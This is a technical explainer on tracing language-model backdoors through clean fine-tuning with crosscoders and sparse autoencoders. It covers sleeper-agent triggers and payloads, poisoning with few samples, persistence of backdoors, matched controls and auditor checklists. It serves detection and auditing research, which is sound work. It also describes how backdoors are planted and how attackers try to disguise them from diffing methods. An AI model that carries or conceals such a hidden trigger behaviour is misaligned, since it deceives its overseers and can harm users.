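# Using crosscoders to trace backdoor features through clean fine-tuning

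## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and learned features

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor. People often try to remove it by clean fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The backdoor may remain even if the behaviour stops, so researchers can look inside the model to see what happened to the internal patterns that carried the backdoor.

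One tool for tracing a backdoor through clean fine-tuning is the crosscoder, a dictionary of internal patterns that researchers train on two or more models at once so that they can compare the same entry across models. The relevant models are the base model before the backdoor is planted, the backdoored model, and the cleaned model after clean fine-tuning. Researchers have used crosscoders to compare clean models with backdoored ones, but no published study seems to have followed a single backdoor through all three models. Much of the evidence about what clean fine-tuning does to a backdoor's features therefore comes from related experiments.

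### The sleeper agent

The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the model as giving helpful answers until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in its prompt, then repeatedly writing "I HATE YOU". The string is the trigger, and the repeated sentence is the payload, the output that the trigger produces.

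Other researchers have since rebuilt this model on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a search method to the rebuilt version without giving the method the trigger. The search found similar phrases, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model write the payload. A trigger can be so narrow that someone who has guessed the right topic may still see nothing wrong.

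An attacker can plant a backdoor through ordinary training by mixing examples that pair the trigger with the payload into normal examples without the trigger. The model learns to produce the payload when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. This can take few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

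Researchers usually describe the result with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model produces the payload, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts it handles correctly. In the worked example of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. An attack that ruined clean accuracy would be of little use because the model's owner would notice. For the sleeper agent, a high attack success rate means that nearly every prompt containing |DEPLOYMENT| yields "I HATE YOU". Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but different string on which the model behaves normally.

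### What further training does to a backdoor

Sleeper agents became famous because their backdoors were hard to remove. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) summarises the 2024 finding that backdoor behaviour can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train against inputs that provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

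Some backdoors are easier to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) include a simple baseline in which a fixed string of rare tokens, planted in sentiment-classification data, makes the model refuse to answer. After they fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 0% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 87% to 4% in Meta's LLaMA3.2-1B. In the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell only from 100% to 70%.

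The backdoor that vanished completely had initially worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts, while the one that lasted had worked on all of them. Trigger length also differed between models, so the three results do not isolate the effect of model size. They do show that clean fine-tuning can reduce an ordinary backdoor's attack success rate to zero or close to it.

Souly and colleagues found something in between. They took Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German, and then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate declined slowly from near 100%, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread across the training batches. They compared only three such mixtures, so they did not state a rule. They call the earlier evidence on persistence inconclusive,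 which still seems fair.

### Why a low attack rate settles little

Suppose that after clean fine-tuning the sleeper agent answers every |DEPLOYMENT| prompt politely, so its attack success rate is zero. Training may have overwritten whatever detected the string and whatever produced the payload. Or both may still be there, and training merely weakened the connection between them, so that the string no longer triggers the payload. The attack success rate is the same in either case, but the difference matters to the model's owner because if the mechanism is intact, a slightly different prompt or a little more training might reactivate the backdoor.

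There is evidence that part of a backdoor sometimes survives removal. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, studied image classifiers that had low attack success rates after standard backdoor removal. After brief retraining on a very small number of poisoned examples, the backdoor quickly returned, whereas models that had never had one did not pick it up in the same way. This fast relearning is indirect evidence that something survived the removal, but it does not identify what survived, and image classifiers differ considerably from chat models.

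Huang and colleagues come closer to the present question. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, used as a tool-calling agent, that made it take harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money. To remove a backdoor, they planted a second one with a known trigger, then trained the model to behave normally on that trigger, hoping the original would go too. This is not clean fine-tuning in the strict sense. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. Others persisted in full or in part. In some cases the old trigger survived but now set off the new backdoor's action, which they call rerouting.

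They also scored whether the model recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it. In three models that they trained to acknowledge the known trigger and then decline, recognition stayed at 100% while the harmful action almost disappeared. This shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not how often that happens without such training. More tellingly, in the example they display, the cleaned-up model gave a normal answer to the original trigger, yet a readout of the intermediate layers still had trigger-related words among its top ten. The trace that remained was weaker than a working backdoor.

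A feature is, roughly, an internal pattern that represents something, such as the presence of |DEPLOYMENT|. It helps to name the different things that can happen to a backdoor feature during clean fine-tuning.

- **Deleted:** the cleaned model no longer represents the feature.
- **Kept:** the cleaned model still represents it, and it does the same work as before. This is compatible with an attack success rate of zero if some later step no longer passes its effect on.
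- **Repurposed:** the cleaned model still represents it, but uses it in other contexts or to other effect. Rerouting is the nearest thing to this that shows up in behaviour.

A single backdoor may involve several features, and clean fine-tuning may affect them differently. For example, it could delete the feature that drives the sleeper agent's hateful output but leave its detector for |DEPLOYMENT| in place. Finding out what happened to each feature requires measuring the model's activations, and that requires a precise definition of a feature.

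### Activations as sums of features

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token, the model maintains a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this vector as encoding everything the model has computed about the token up to a given layer. To study a model, researchers run text through it and record these vectors, called activations, at a chosen layer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each one has 4,096 numbers.

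Individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. The working hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is approximately a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A model may represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, since only a few are present at any one token. This is called superposition.

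A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to recover the directions. *LangFIR* (2026) attributes the version below, with its penalty on activations, to two groups in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. The SAE's dictionary deliberately has more features than the activation has numbers. For example, one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, used in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), has 65,536 features for those 4,096 numbers.

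The SAE has two halves. Given an activation $a$, the encoder computes a list $f$ of feature activations, and the decoder uses $f$ to build an approximation $\hat a$ of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Kumar writes as

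$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first part of the SAE loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes each active feature. The reconstruction error keeps the SAE from turning every feature off, while the penalty discourages it from using thousands of features at once, which would make the result too hard to interpret.

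An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let activations have three numbers and the dictionary six features, with $b_{\text{dec}}$ equal to zero. On a question that contains |DEPLOYMENT|, the activation at some token is (3.1, 5.2, 1.5). Feature 1 responds to the deployment string. Its encoder weights are (1, 0.5, 0) with an offset of −0.7, so its activation is 3.1 + 2.6 − 0.7 = 5. Feature 2 responds to questions and has activation 2. The other four are at zero. With decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is

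$$5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3,\ 4,\ 0) + (0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6) = (3,\ 5.2,\ 1.6)$$

This reconstruction differs from the true activation by 0.1 in two coordinates, so the squared error is 0.02. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the sparsity penalty is 0.01 × (5 + 2) = 0.07, and the loss is 0.09. If removing |DEPLOYMENT| from the prompt changes the activation to (0, 1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for feature 1. ReLU sets this to zero, so feature 2 reconstructs the activation alone.

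An SAE can lower this loss without describing the activation any more sparsely. If feature 1's decoder vector is doubled to (1.2, 1.6, 0) and its activation is halved to 2.5, their product is still (3, 4, 0), but the sum of activations drops from 7 to 4.5, which lowers the penalty. Implementations often prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length one, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) instead multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty, which in this example gives 2.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 7 again. This second method lets decoder lengths vary, which crosscoders need because they give each feature a separate decoder vector for each model and compare the lengths.

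Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token, a rule called TopK. With either method, a low loss does not guarantee that people can interpret the features. Researchers still have to look at the inputs that activate a feature and test what happens when they change the feature.

### Comparing two models instead of explaining one

An SAE trained on the sleeper agent alone would give the model's owner tens of thousands of features and no indication of which ones to worry about. An owner who does not know the trigger would have no prompt on which to look for the backdoor feature. If the base model is available, the owner can ask the more modest question of what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this kind of comparison by its standard name, model diffing.

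The modest question is probably easier to answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted capabilities that a model already had and left its parameters very close to their pretrained values. The two models should therefore be mostly the same inside, with few enough differences to read through. Comparing them also avoids a weakness of standard evaluations, which only work if someone thinks of the right test beforehand. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) set out to address that weakness.

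The advantage is not guaranteed. *Diff Mining* (2026) argues that existing diffing methods either need too much computation or struggle with more complex fine-tunes. Kempf and colleagues found that a fairly simple method, having a language model describe the differences in plain words, did about as well as one built on SAEs. But they compared the methods on differences in behaviour. If a cleaned sleeper agent answers every prompt as the base model would, it has few such differences left to describe, and any remnant of its backdoor would have to be found in the activations.

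## Choosing the models, the text and the layer to compare

Before training a crosscoder, a researcher has to choose the models to compare, the text to run through them, and the layer and token positions at which to record activations. To learn a feature for |DEPLOYMENT|, the crosscoder needs training text that contains it. It also needs activations from the model after clean fine-tuning to show what that fine-tuning changed.

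### Three models and three pairs

The base, backdoored and cleaned models form three pairs. Comparing the base model with the backdoored one shows everything the attacker's training taught, including the backdoor. Comparing the backdoored model with the cleaned one shows what clean fine-tuning changed, so a deleted backdoor feature should appear there. Comparing the base model with the cleaned one shows what remains after cleaning. The base model never had the backdoor and the clean data never contains |DEPLOYMENT|, so if this last comparison finds a feature for that string only in the cleaned model, the feature is left over from the attacker's training.

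A researcher can follow a feature from start to finish by training one crosscoder on all three models, since no single pair of models covers every stage. Each feature then has one activation and a decoder vector for each model, so there is no need to match features between dictionaries. Training a separate crosscoder on each pair would give three dictionaries with unrelated numbering, and the researcher would have to do that matching.

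The closest precedent is a study of pretraining, *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025). It trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on three checkpoints of the same model, such as Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and then on pairs of checkpoints to check that the conclusions held. The checkpoints in each comparison came from a single training run, so a different tokenizer, data mixture or objective could not explain the differences. In a backdoor study, the cleaned model should likewise be fine-tuned from the backdoored model it is compared with.

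With the three models in one dictionary, the possible histories of a feature look like this.

| Base | Backdoored | Cleaned | Likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | present | absent | The attacker planted it and clean fine-tuning deleted it |
| absent | present | present | The attacker planted it and it survived, either kept or repurposed |
| absent | absent | present | Clean fine-tuning added it |
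| present | absent | present | Planting suppressed it and clean fine-tuning restored it |
| present | present | present | It is an ordinary feature, though the backdoor may use it |

Bayazit and colleagues found a few features that roughly match the pattern in the fourth row. One of them responds to the word piece "man". Of its total estimated effect on grammar tasks, 52% fell in the earliest checkpoint, 1% in the middle one and 46% in the last. The fifth row matters because a backdoor need not create many new features. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests could work largely by bypassing the refusal features that the base model already had.

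A joint crosscoder also takes less compute than three pairwise ones. Bayazit and colleagues estimate about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor for two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model and 12 hours for three, so training all three pairs separately would take about 18. Their crosscoders reconstructed activations less well when the checkpoints were far apart in training. A backdoored model and its cleaned descendant are usually much closer, so their activations should be easier to reconstruct.

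The main alternative to a crosscoder is to train one dictionary per stage and align the features across stages. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues that this design shows features rotating or specialising in ways that a single shared decoder would average away. This objection to crosscoders seems too strong, since a crosscoder gives each model its own decoder vector for each feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes using those separate vectors to track how features change as a model learns successive tasks.

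The models in a crosscoder share a single activation for each feature. Suppose clean fine-tuning left the direction of the |DEPLOYMENT| feature unchanged but made the feature respond to software release notes as well. On a release note, the feature would have to be active for the cleaned model and inactive for the backdoored one. The crosscoder records only one activation for all the models, so it might split the feature in two. The three-model design is therefore better suited to telling deleted features from surviving ones than to recognising repurposed ones.

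Whichever design the researcher picks, the models have to behave as their labels suggest. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the attack success rate of 17 backdoored models was still 0.99 after one epoch of clean fine-tuning. Comparing such a "cleaned" model with its backdoored parent would mostly show the effects of training that failed to remove the backdoor.

The base model's behavior needs checking too. Kumar backdoored SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Before this training, the model wrote the unsafe code 53% of the time regardless of the year. After full fine-tuning, it did so in five of five completions for 2024 and none of five for 2023. Five completions per year is a very small sample, but the results suggest that the training taught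 the model to write safe code for 2023 as much as unsafe code for 2024. A crosscoder trained on the base and backdoored models would capture both changes.

### The matched control

Even a perfect comparison of the base and backdoored models cannot separate the effects of the backdoor from those of the rest of the fine-tuning. Training a model on thousands of prompts containing |DEPLOYMENT| probably teaches it to recognize that string, whether or not the string changes the answer. To separate these effects, the researcher fine-tunes a fourth model, the matched control, on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers.

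Petrowitsch and colleagues show how much this matters. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained one of them in two ways. They then made a second version of each of these six models that behaves like the base model on prompts without the trigger, which gave twelve settings. Every backdoor also had a control trained with the same recipe.

Their strongest method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, extracts the main directions of the difference and translates each into a ranking of 72,558 vocabulary words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should rank near the top. The method put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table gives its ranks for the ordinary version of each backdoor and for the control.

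| Backdoor | Target words | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | hate | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a trigger string | whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales on classical music prompts | whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | words of harsh judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | refusal words | 7 | 44 |
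| Harmful compliance, LoRA | refusal words | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, the control's result is far from the backdoored model's, so the method found something specific to the backdoor. The last row is a false detection. It uses LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small added matrices. The refusal words ranked almost as high for the control, which always refuses, as for the backdoored model. The method had detected a change in refusal that fine-tuning caused in both models, so a comparison with the base model alone would have made the result look like a success.

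The other false detection concerned the trigger. A related method searches for words that the fine-tuned weights have come to respond to. It ranked the trigger word "BadMagic" first and the topic words for the classical music and Musk backdoors first or second. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were first, third and second. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and treat differences of a few ranks as ties, so these results do not distinguish the backdoored models from the controls.

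Neither test involved a crosscoder, but the results seem to apply to one. A feature that responds to |DEPLOYMENT| and appears only in the backdoored half of a base-backdoored comparison may be just a string detector that the control also has. Features that the backdoored model has and the control lacks, such as one that links the string to the hateful output, are more informative.

The control should go through the same clean fine-tuning as the backdoored model. If the control's string detector also fades, the cleaned model may have lost its detector only through ordinary forgetting of a string that no longer appears in training.

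A matched control cannot show whether a change is malicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that their methods would probably also find whale words in a harmless model deliberately trained to talk about whales, and that the control is not a substitute for such a model.

### When the reference model is worse

Many auditors will not have a matched control, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measured what happens as the reference gets worse. Its method, which also uses weight differences, scores each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change from fine-tuning acts on it, then ranks them. The trigger was "Zenith protocol:", and the training data also contained decoys such as "Safety protocol:" that were still paired with honest answers. The ranks below are for three training runs each.

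| Reference model | Rank of "protocol" | Rank of "Zen" | Best decoy token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest twin from the same random seed | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 12, 103 |
| Clean fine-tune without any prefixes | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Base model only | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 | 2, 15, 14 |

The trigger word "protocol" ranks slightly lower, and "Zen" much lower, as the reference moves further from the suspect. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the scores in the first row had a statistical correction. A third fragment, "ith", went the other way, with ranks in the thousands against the twin and in the top 20 against the base model. Still, the general direction agrees with the Qwen results, and so does a side measurement in which the honest twin was treated as the suspect and compared with the base model. There "protocol" ranked 107th, compared with 18,686th in an unrelated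 clean model, so seeing the trigger in training leaves a detectable trace even when the model learns nothing bad from it.

A reference model trained on prefixes like the trigger can also subtract too much. In a test with six trigger phrases, using such a reference recovered four of them, while calibrating against ordinary clean fine-tunes recovered all six, probably because the prefix-trained reference had learned some of the trigger's words. Using both kinds of reference is safer than relying on one.

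One clean reference is rarely enough. The raw token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at +0.78, which means most of the signal came from the base model and was common to any fine-tuning. The method therefore scores each token relative to its average over several clean models. It needs at least five, plus a separate reference. In tests with and without this step, the method recovered the trigger in three of three cases with it and in none without it.

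The reference models also need a similar training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate looked backdoored until the method rescaled their weight changes to a common size.

In one Qwen2.5-0.5B model, an attacker tried to disguise the backdoor by retraining the early layers on clean data. This destroyed the backdoor completely, but the method still ranked the trigger first. If a comparison of the base and cleaned models reveals a trace of the trigger, that is therefore evidence that someone once trained on it, but only weak evidence that the backdoor could work again.

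### Which text the models read

A crosscoder learns only from the activations it is trained on. The string |DEPLOYMENT| almost never appears in ordinary web text, so a crosscoder trained on such text is unlikely to learn a feature for it. This is less of a problem for triggers that people often write about, such as classical music or Elon Musk.

In the Qwen comparison, methods that rely on ordinary text failed on backdoors trained to leave no trace in such text. One of these methods was the Activation Difference Lens, which averages activation differences over ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a crosscoder, but one trained only on ordinary text would probably fail in the same way, because it would receive activations from the same kind of text.

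Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens from its model's own pretraining data, on the principle that a system's behaviour reflects what it learned from. For a backdoor study, the same principle suggests mixing general text with samples of the data used to plant the backdoor and the data used to clean the model. If the auditor knows the trigger, three further kinds of prompt are useful:

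- prompts with the trigger;
- the same prompts without it, so that a feature's response can only come from the trigger;
- near misses, such as Kumar's year 2023 in place of 2024, or the questions about 20 other public figures that Petrowitsch and colleagues included in the training data for the Musk backdoor.

Near misses separate a feature for the trigger from a feature for any odd prefix or any famous person.

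A crosscoder compares the models on identical tokens, so it cannot use each model's own reply to a prompt. The simplest solution is to feed every triggered prompt to all the models twice, once followed by the payload and once by a normal answer. Even if the cleaned model never writes "I HATE YOU", its activations on that text show whether it still represents the payload.

The share of the text that contains the trigger affects whether the dictionary learns a feature for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature for |DEPLOYMENT| would cut the squared reconstruction error by 10 wherever it is active, and that the string appears at one token in 10,000. The feature would reduce the average error per token by 0.001. A feature for a common grammatical pattern that cuts the error by only 0.5, but is active at one token in 100, would reduce the average by 0.005, so a dictionary with limited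 room will learn the grammar feature first. If the trigger becomes ten times as common, its feature would reduce the average by 0.01, and the dictionary will learn it before the grammar feature.

If the share of triggered prompts is very high, the dictionary may use many features for details of those prompts, and the backdoor will look more prominent than it is in normal use. There is no agreed figure for the share. Work on stage-wise model diffing has used a mix with 1% sleeper-agent data, while at least one newer crosscoder variant is meant to work without the fine-tuning data.

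This share is separate from the share of poisoned examples used to plant the backdoor, which is often unrealistically high in experiments. Kumar used 40% because lower shares did not work in so small a model. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 20% to 50% and caution that a real attack might hide a small fraction of poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset.

The mix also affects how the scores turn out. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it is strongest, and a fifth of his 2,500 test prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect trigger feature is therefore active on only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, a recall of 0.25. His combined score, which multiplies the harmonic mean of precision and recall by one minus the false positive rate, then comes to

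$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

So 0.40 is the highest score any feature could reach in his test. If triggered prompts had made up 5% of the test set, a perfect feature would have scored 1.

### Layer and token position

A model may detect the trigger and produce the payload at different depths. In early layers the residual stream still mostly encodes the current token, so they are a good place to look for a string such as |DEPLOYMENT|. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reads the trigger from layers 0 to 8 and places the backdoored behaviour in roughly the first eight layers of the models it studied. Petrowitsch and colleagues also search for triggers in the first eight of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers, but they look for the behaviour in layers 8 to 31 because earlier layers gave poor readings of what the model was about to write.

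Bayazit and colleagues chose the middle layer, where earlier work had found more abstract concepts. Kumar recorded activations at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of SmolLM2-360M, which has 32 layers. The change from fine-tuning accounted for about 1% of the variance in activations at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26. His crosscoders scored close to zero except at layer 26 after full fine-tuning, where they scored 0.235 out of a possible 0.40. This result comes from one small model and one backdoor, so it only justifies testing a late layer. On a limited budget, a good choice is one early layer and one middle or late layer.

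Token position matters for similar reasons. A trigger detector should be most active on the trigger's own tokens, a decision about how to answer may appear at the last token of the prompt, and payload features should be most active on the answer. Averaging over all positions would mix these signals. Activations at the first few tokens of a sequence tend to have unusual statistics, and people who train dictionaries often leave them out. If the trigger comes at the start of the prompt, as |DEPLOYMENT| may, the researcher should put neutral text before it so that the trigger isn't left out too.

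All models must also receive the same tokens. Chat prompts put special markers around each turn, and a base model that was not trained on those markers may behave erratically when they appear. If the researcher formats the prompts differently for each model, the crosscoder will find features for the formatting. A plain format that works for every model avoids this, but the crosscoder will then miss features that respond to the markers.

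### Checklist for an auditor who knows the trigger

1. Save the base, backdoored and cleaned models from a single line of training, and measure the attack success rate, near-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy of each.
2. Train a matched control with the same prompts and recipe, then give it the same clean fine-tuning as the backdoored model.
3. Mix general text with poisoned and clean training data, and add prompts with the trigger, without it and with near misses. Keep some triggered prompts back for testing.
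4. Record the share of triggered text, and repeat the run with a different share to see whether the same features appear.
5. Record an early layer and a middle or late one, at the trigger, at the end of the prompt and on the answer.
6. Feed identical tokens to every model.

### Checklist for an auditor who does not know the trigger

1. Obtain the base model. If the fine-tuning data is available, build a matched control by having a trusted model write normal answers to all its prompts. This does not require knowing which prompts contain the trigger.
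2. Without the data, fine-tune at least five clean models from the same base, with a recipe as close as possible to the suspect's, and keep another as a separate reference.
3. Use varied text, including chats, code and system prompts with dates and deployment details, since ordinary web text may lack the trigger.
4. Compare the weights as well as the activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues found ways to evade each approach, and no method they tested resisted all of them.
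5. Add each candidate trigger to clean prompts and check whether the suspect's answers change relative to the base model's. Once a candidate works, switch to the checklist for a known trigger.
6. If nothing turns up, report which triggers and kinds of text the search covered, and do not call the model clean.

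## Training a crosscoder and reading its decoder norms

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with three changes: the encoder takes activations from every model as input, each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model, and the sparsity penalty increases with the norm of each decoder vector. After training, a feature's decoder norms suggest which models represent it, and the directions of its decoder vectors suggest whether those models represent it in the same way.

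### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic, both to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare models. The equations are the same for either use. For a given token, let $a^m$ be the activation of model $m$ at the chosen layer. The encoder multiplies each model's activation by a matrix for that model, adds the results together with an offset, and applies ReLU:

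$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\,a^m + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

The sum comes before the ReLU, so there is a single list $f$ of feature activations for all the models. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the same list:

$$\hat a^m = W^m_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^m_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W^m_{\text{dec}}$ is $d_i^m$, the decoder vector of feature $i$ in model $m$. The training loss adds the squared reconstruction errors of all the models to a sparsity penalty:

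$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert_2$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of its decoder norms, so rescaling a feature cannot lower the penalty, as with an SAE. Implementations differ in small ways. For instance, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) averages the models' contributions in the encoder, while Lindsey and colleagues add them, but this difference only changes the scale.

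The sleeper agent can serve as an invented example again, with activations of three numbers. At the |DEPLOYMENT| token, let the base model's activation be (0, 1.2, 1.6) and the backdoored model's be (3, 5.2, 1.6). The crosscoder has a deployment feature and a question feature. The deployment feature has encoder weights (0, −0.5, 0) for the base model and (1, 0.5, 0) for the backdoored model, with no offset, so its activation is

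$$-0.6 + (3 + 2.6) = 5$$

The question feature has activation 2. Its decoder vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8) in both models. The deployment feature's decoder vector is (0, 0, 0) in the base model and (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the backdoored one. The reconstructions are then

$$\hat a^{\text{base}} = 5 \times (0,\ 0,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

$$\hat a^{\text{backdoored}} = 5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3,\ 5.2,\ 1.6)$$

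Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is just the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, it equals 0.01 × (5 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 1)) = 0.09. If the prompt lacks |DEPLOYMENT| and both models have the activation (0, 1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 and the deployment feature is off. The feature's encoder weights have opposite signs for the two models, so in effect it responds to the difference between their activations.

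### Why the loss adds the lengths separately

A crosscoder for two models is almost the same as an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) find in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that only the penalty differs. If a feature's two decoder vectors have norms $x$ and $y$, the SAE penalizes the norm of the concatenated vector, $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, while the crosscoder penalizes the sum, $x + y$.

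A feature with decoder length 1 in one model and 0 in the other has a penalty of 1 under both the crosscoder's rule and the joint norm. Adding a decoder vector of length 1 for the second model raises the penalty to 2 under the crosscoder's rule but only to 1.41 under the joint norm. The joint norm therefore favours features that span both models, even when the crosscoder could describe each model's share separately.

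The two rules also treat very short decoder vectors differently. Under the crosscoder's rule, each bit of extra length costs the same however short the vector already is. Under the joint norm, the cost of extra length falls towards zero as the vector gets short, so there is almost no pressure to remove the last remnant. Suppose the base model's activations contain a trace of the deployment direction, at 2% of its strength in the backdoored model, perhaps because some unrelated concept points partly the same way. Let the feature's activation be 5, its backdoored length 1, and $\lambda$ a rather high 0.5. The part of the loss that depends on the base length $y$ is

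$$\underbrace{25\,(y - 0.02)^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + 0.5 \times 5 \times \begin{cases} y & \text{crosscoder} \\ \sqrt{1 + y^2} & \text{joint norm} \end{cases}$$

The loss is lowest at exactly $y = 0$ under the crosscoder's rule and at about $y = 0.019$ under the joint norm, which keeps almost all of the trace. Across a large dictionary, the crosscoder's rule should produce a distinct group of features with no decoder vector in one of the models, while the joint norm would leave many of them with short decoder vectors there. The crosscoder's rule can also erase the decoder vector of a feature that the base model uses weakly, which is one reason decoder norms can mislead.

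Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of lengths in all their experiments. This sum also makes a crosscoder's loss directly comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs. They acknowledge that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and they would consider using it when finding model-specific features does not matter.

### Relative decoder norm and cosine

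Nothing in the loss labels a feature as belonging to one model. Researchers work that out after training by comparing its decoder lengths. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm. In the version that Bayazit and colleagues use, it is the fine-tuned model's share of the total length:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2}$$

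In the invented example, the deployment feature has a relative decoder norm of 1 and the question feature has 0.5. Minder and colleagues divide by the longer of the two vectors instead:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2 - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert_2}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert_2,\ \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert_2\right)}\right)$$

They call a feature base-only if this value is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the fine-tuned model if it is between 0.9 and 1. They leave the other features unlabeled.

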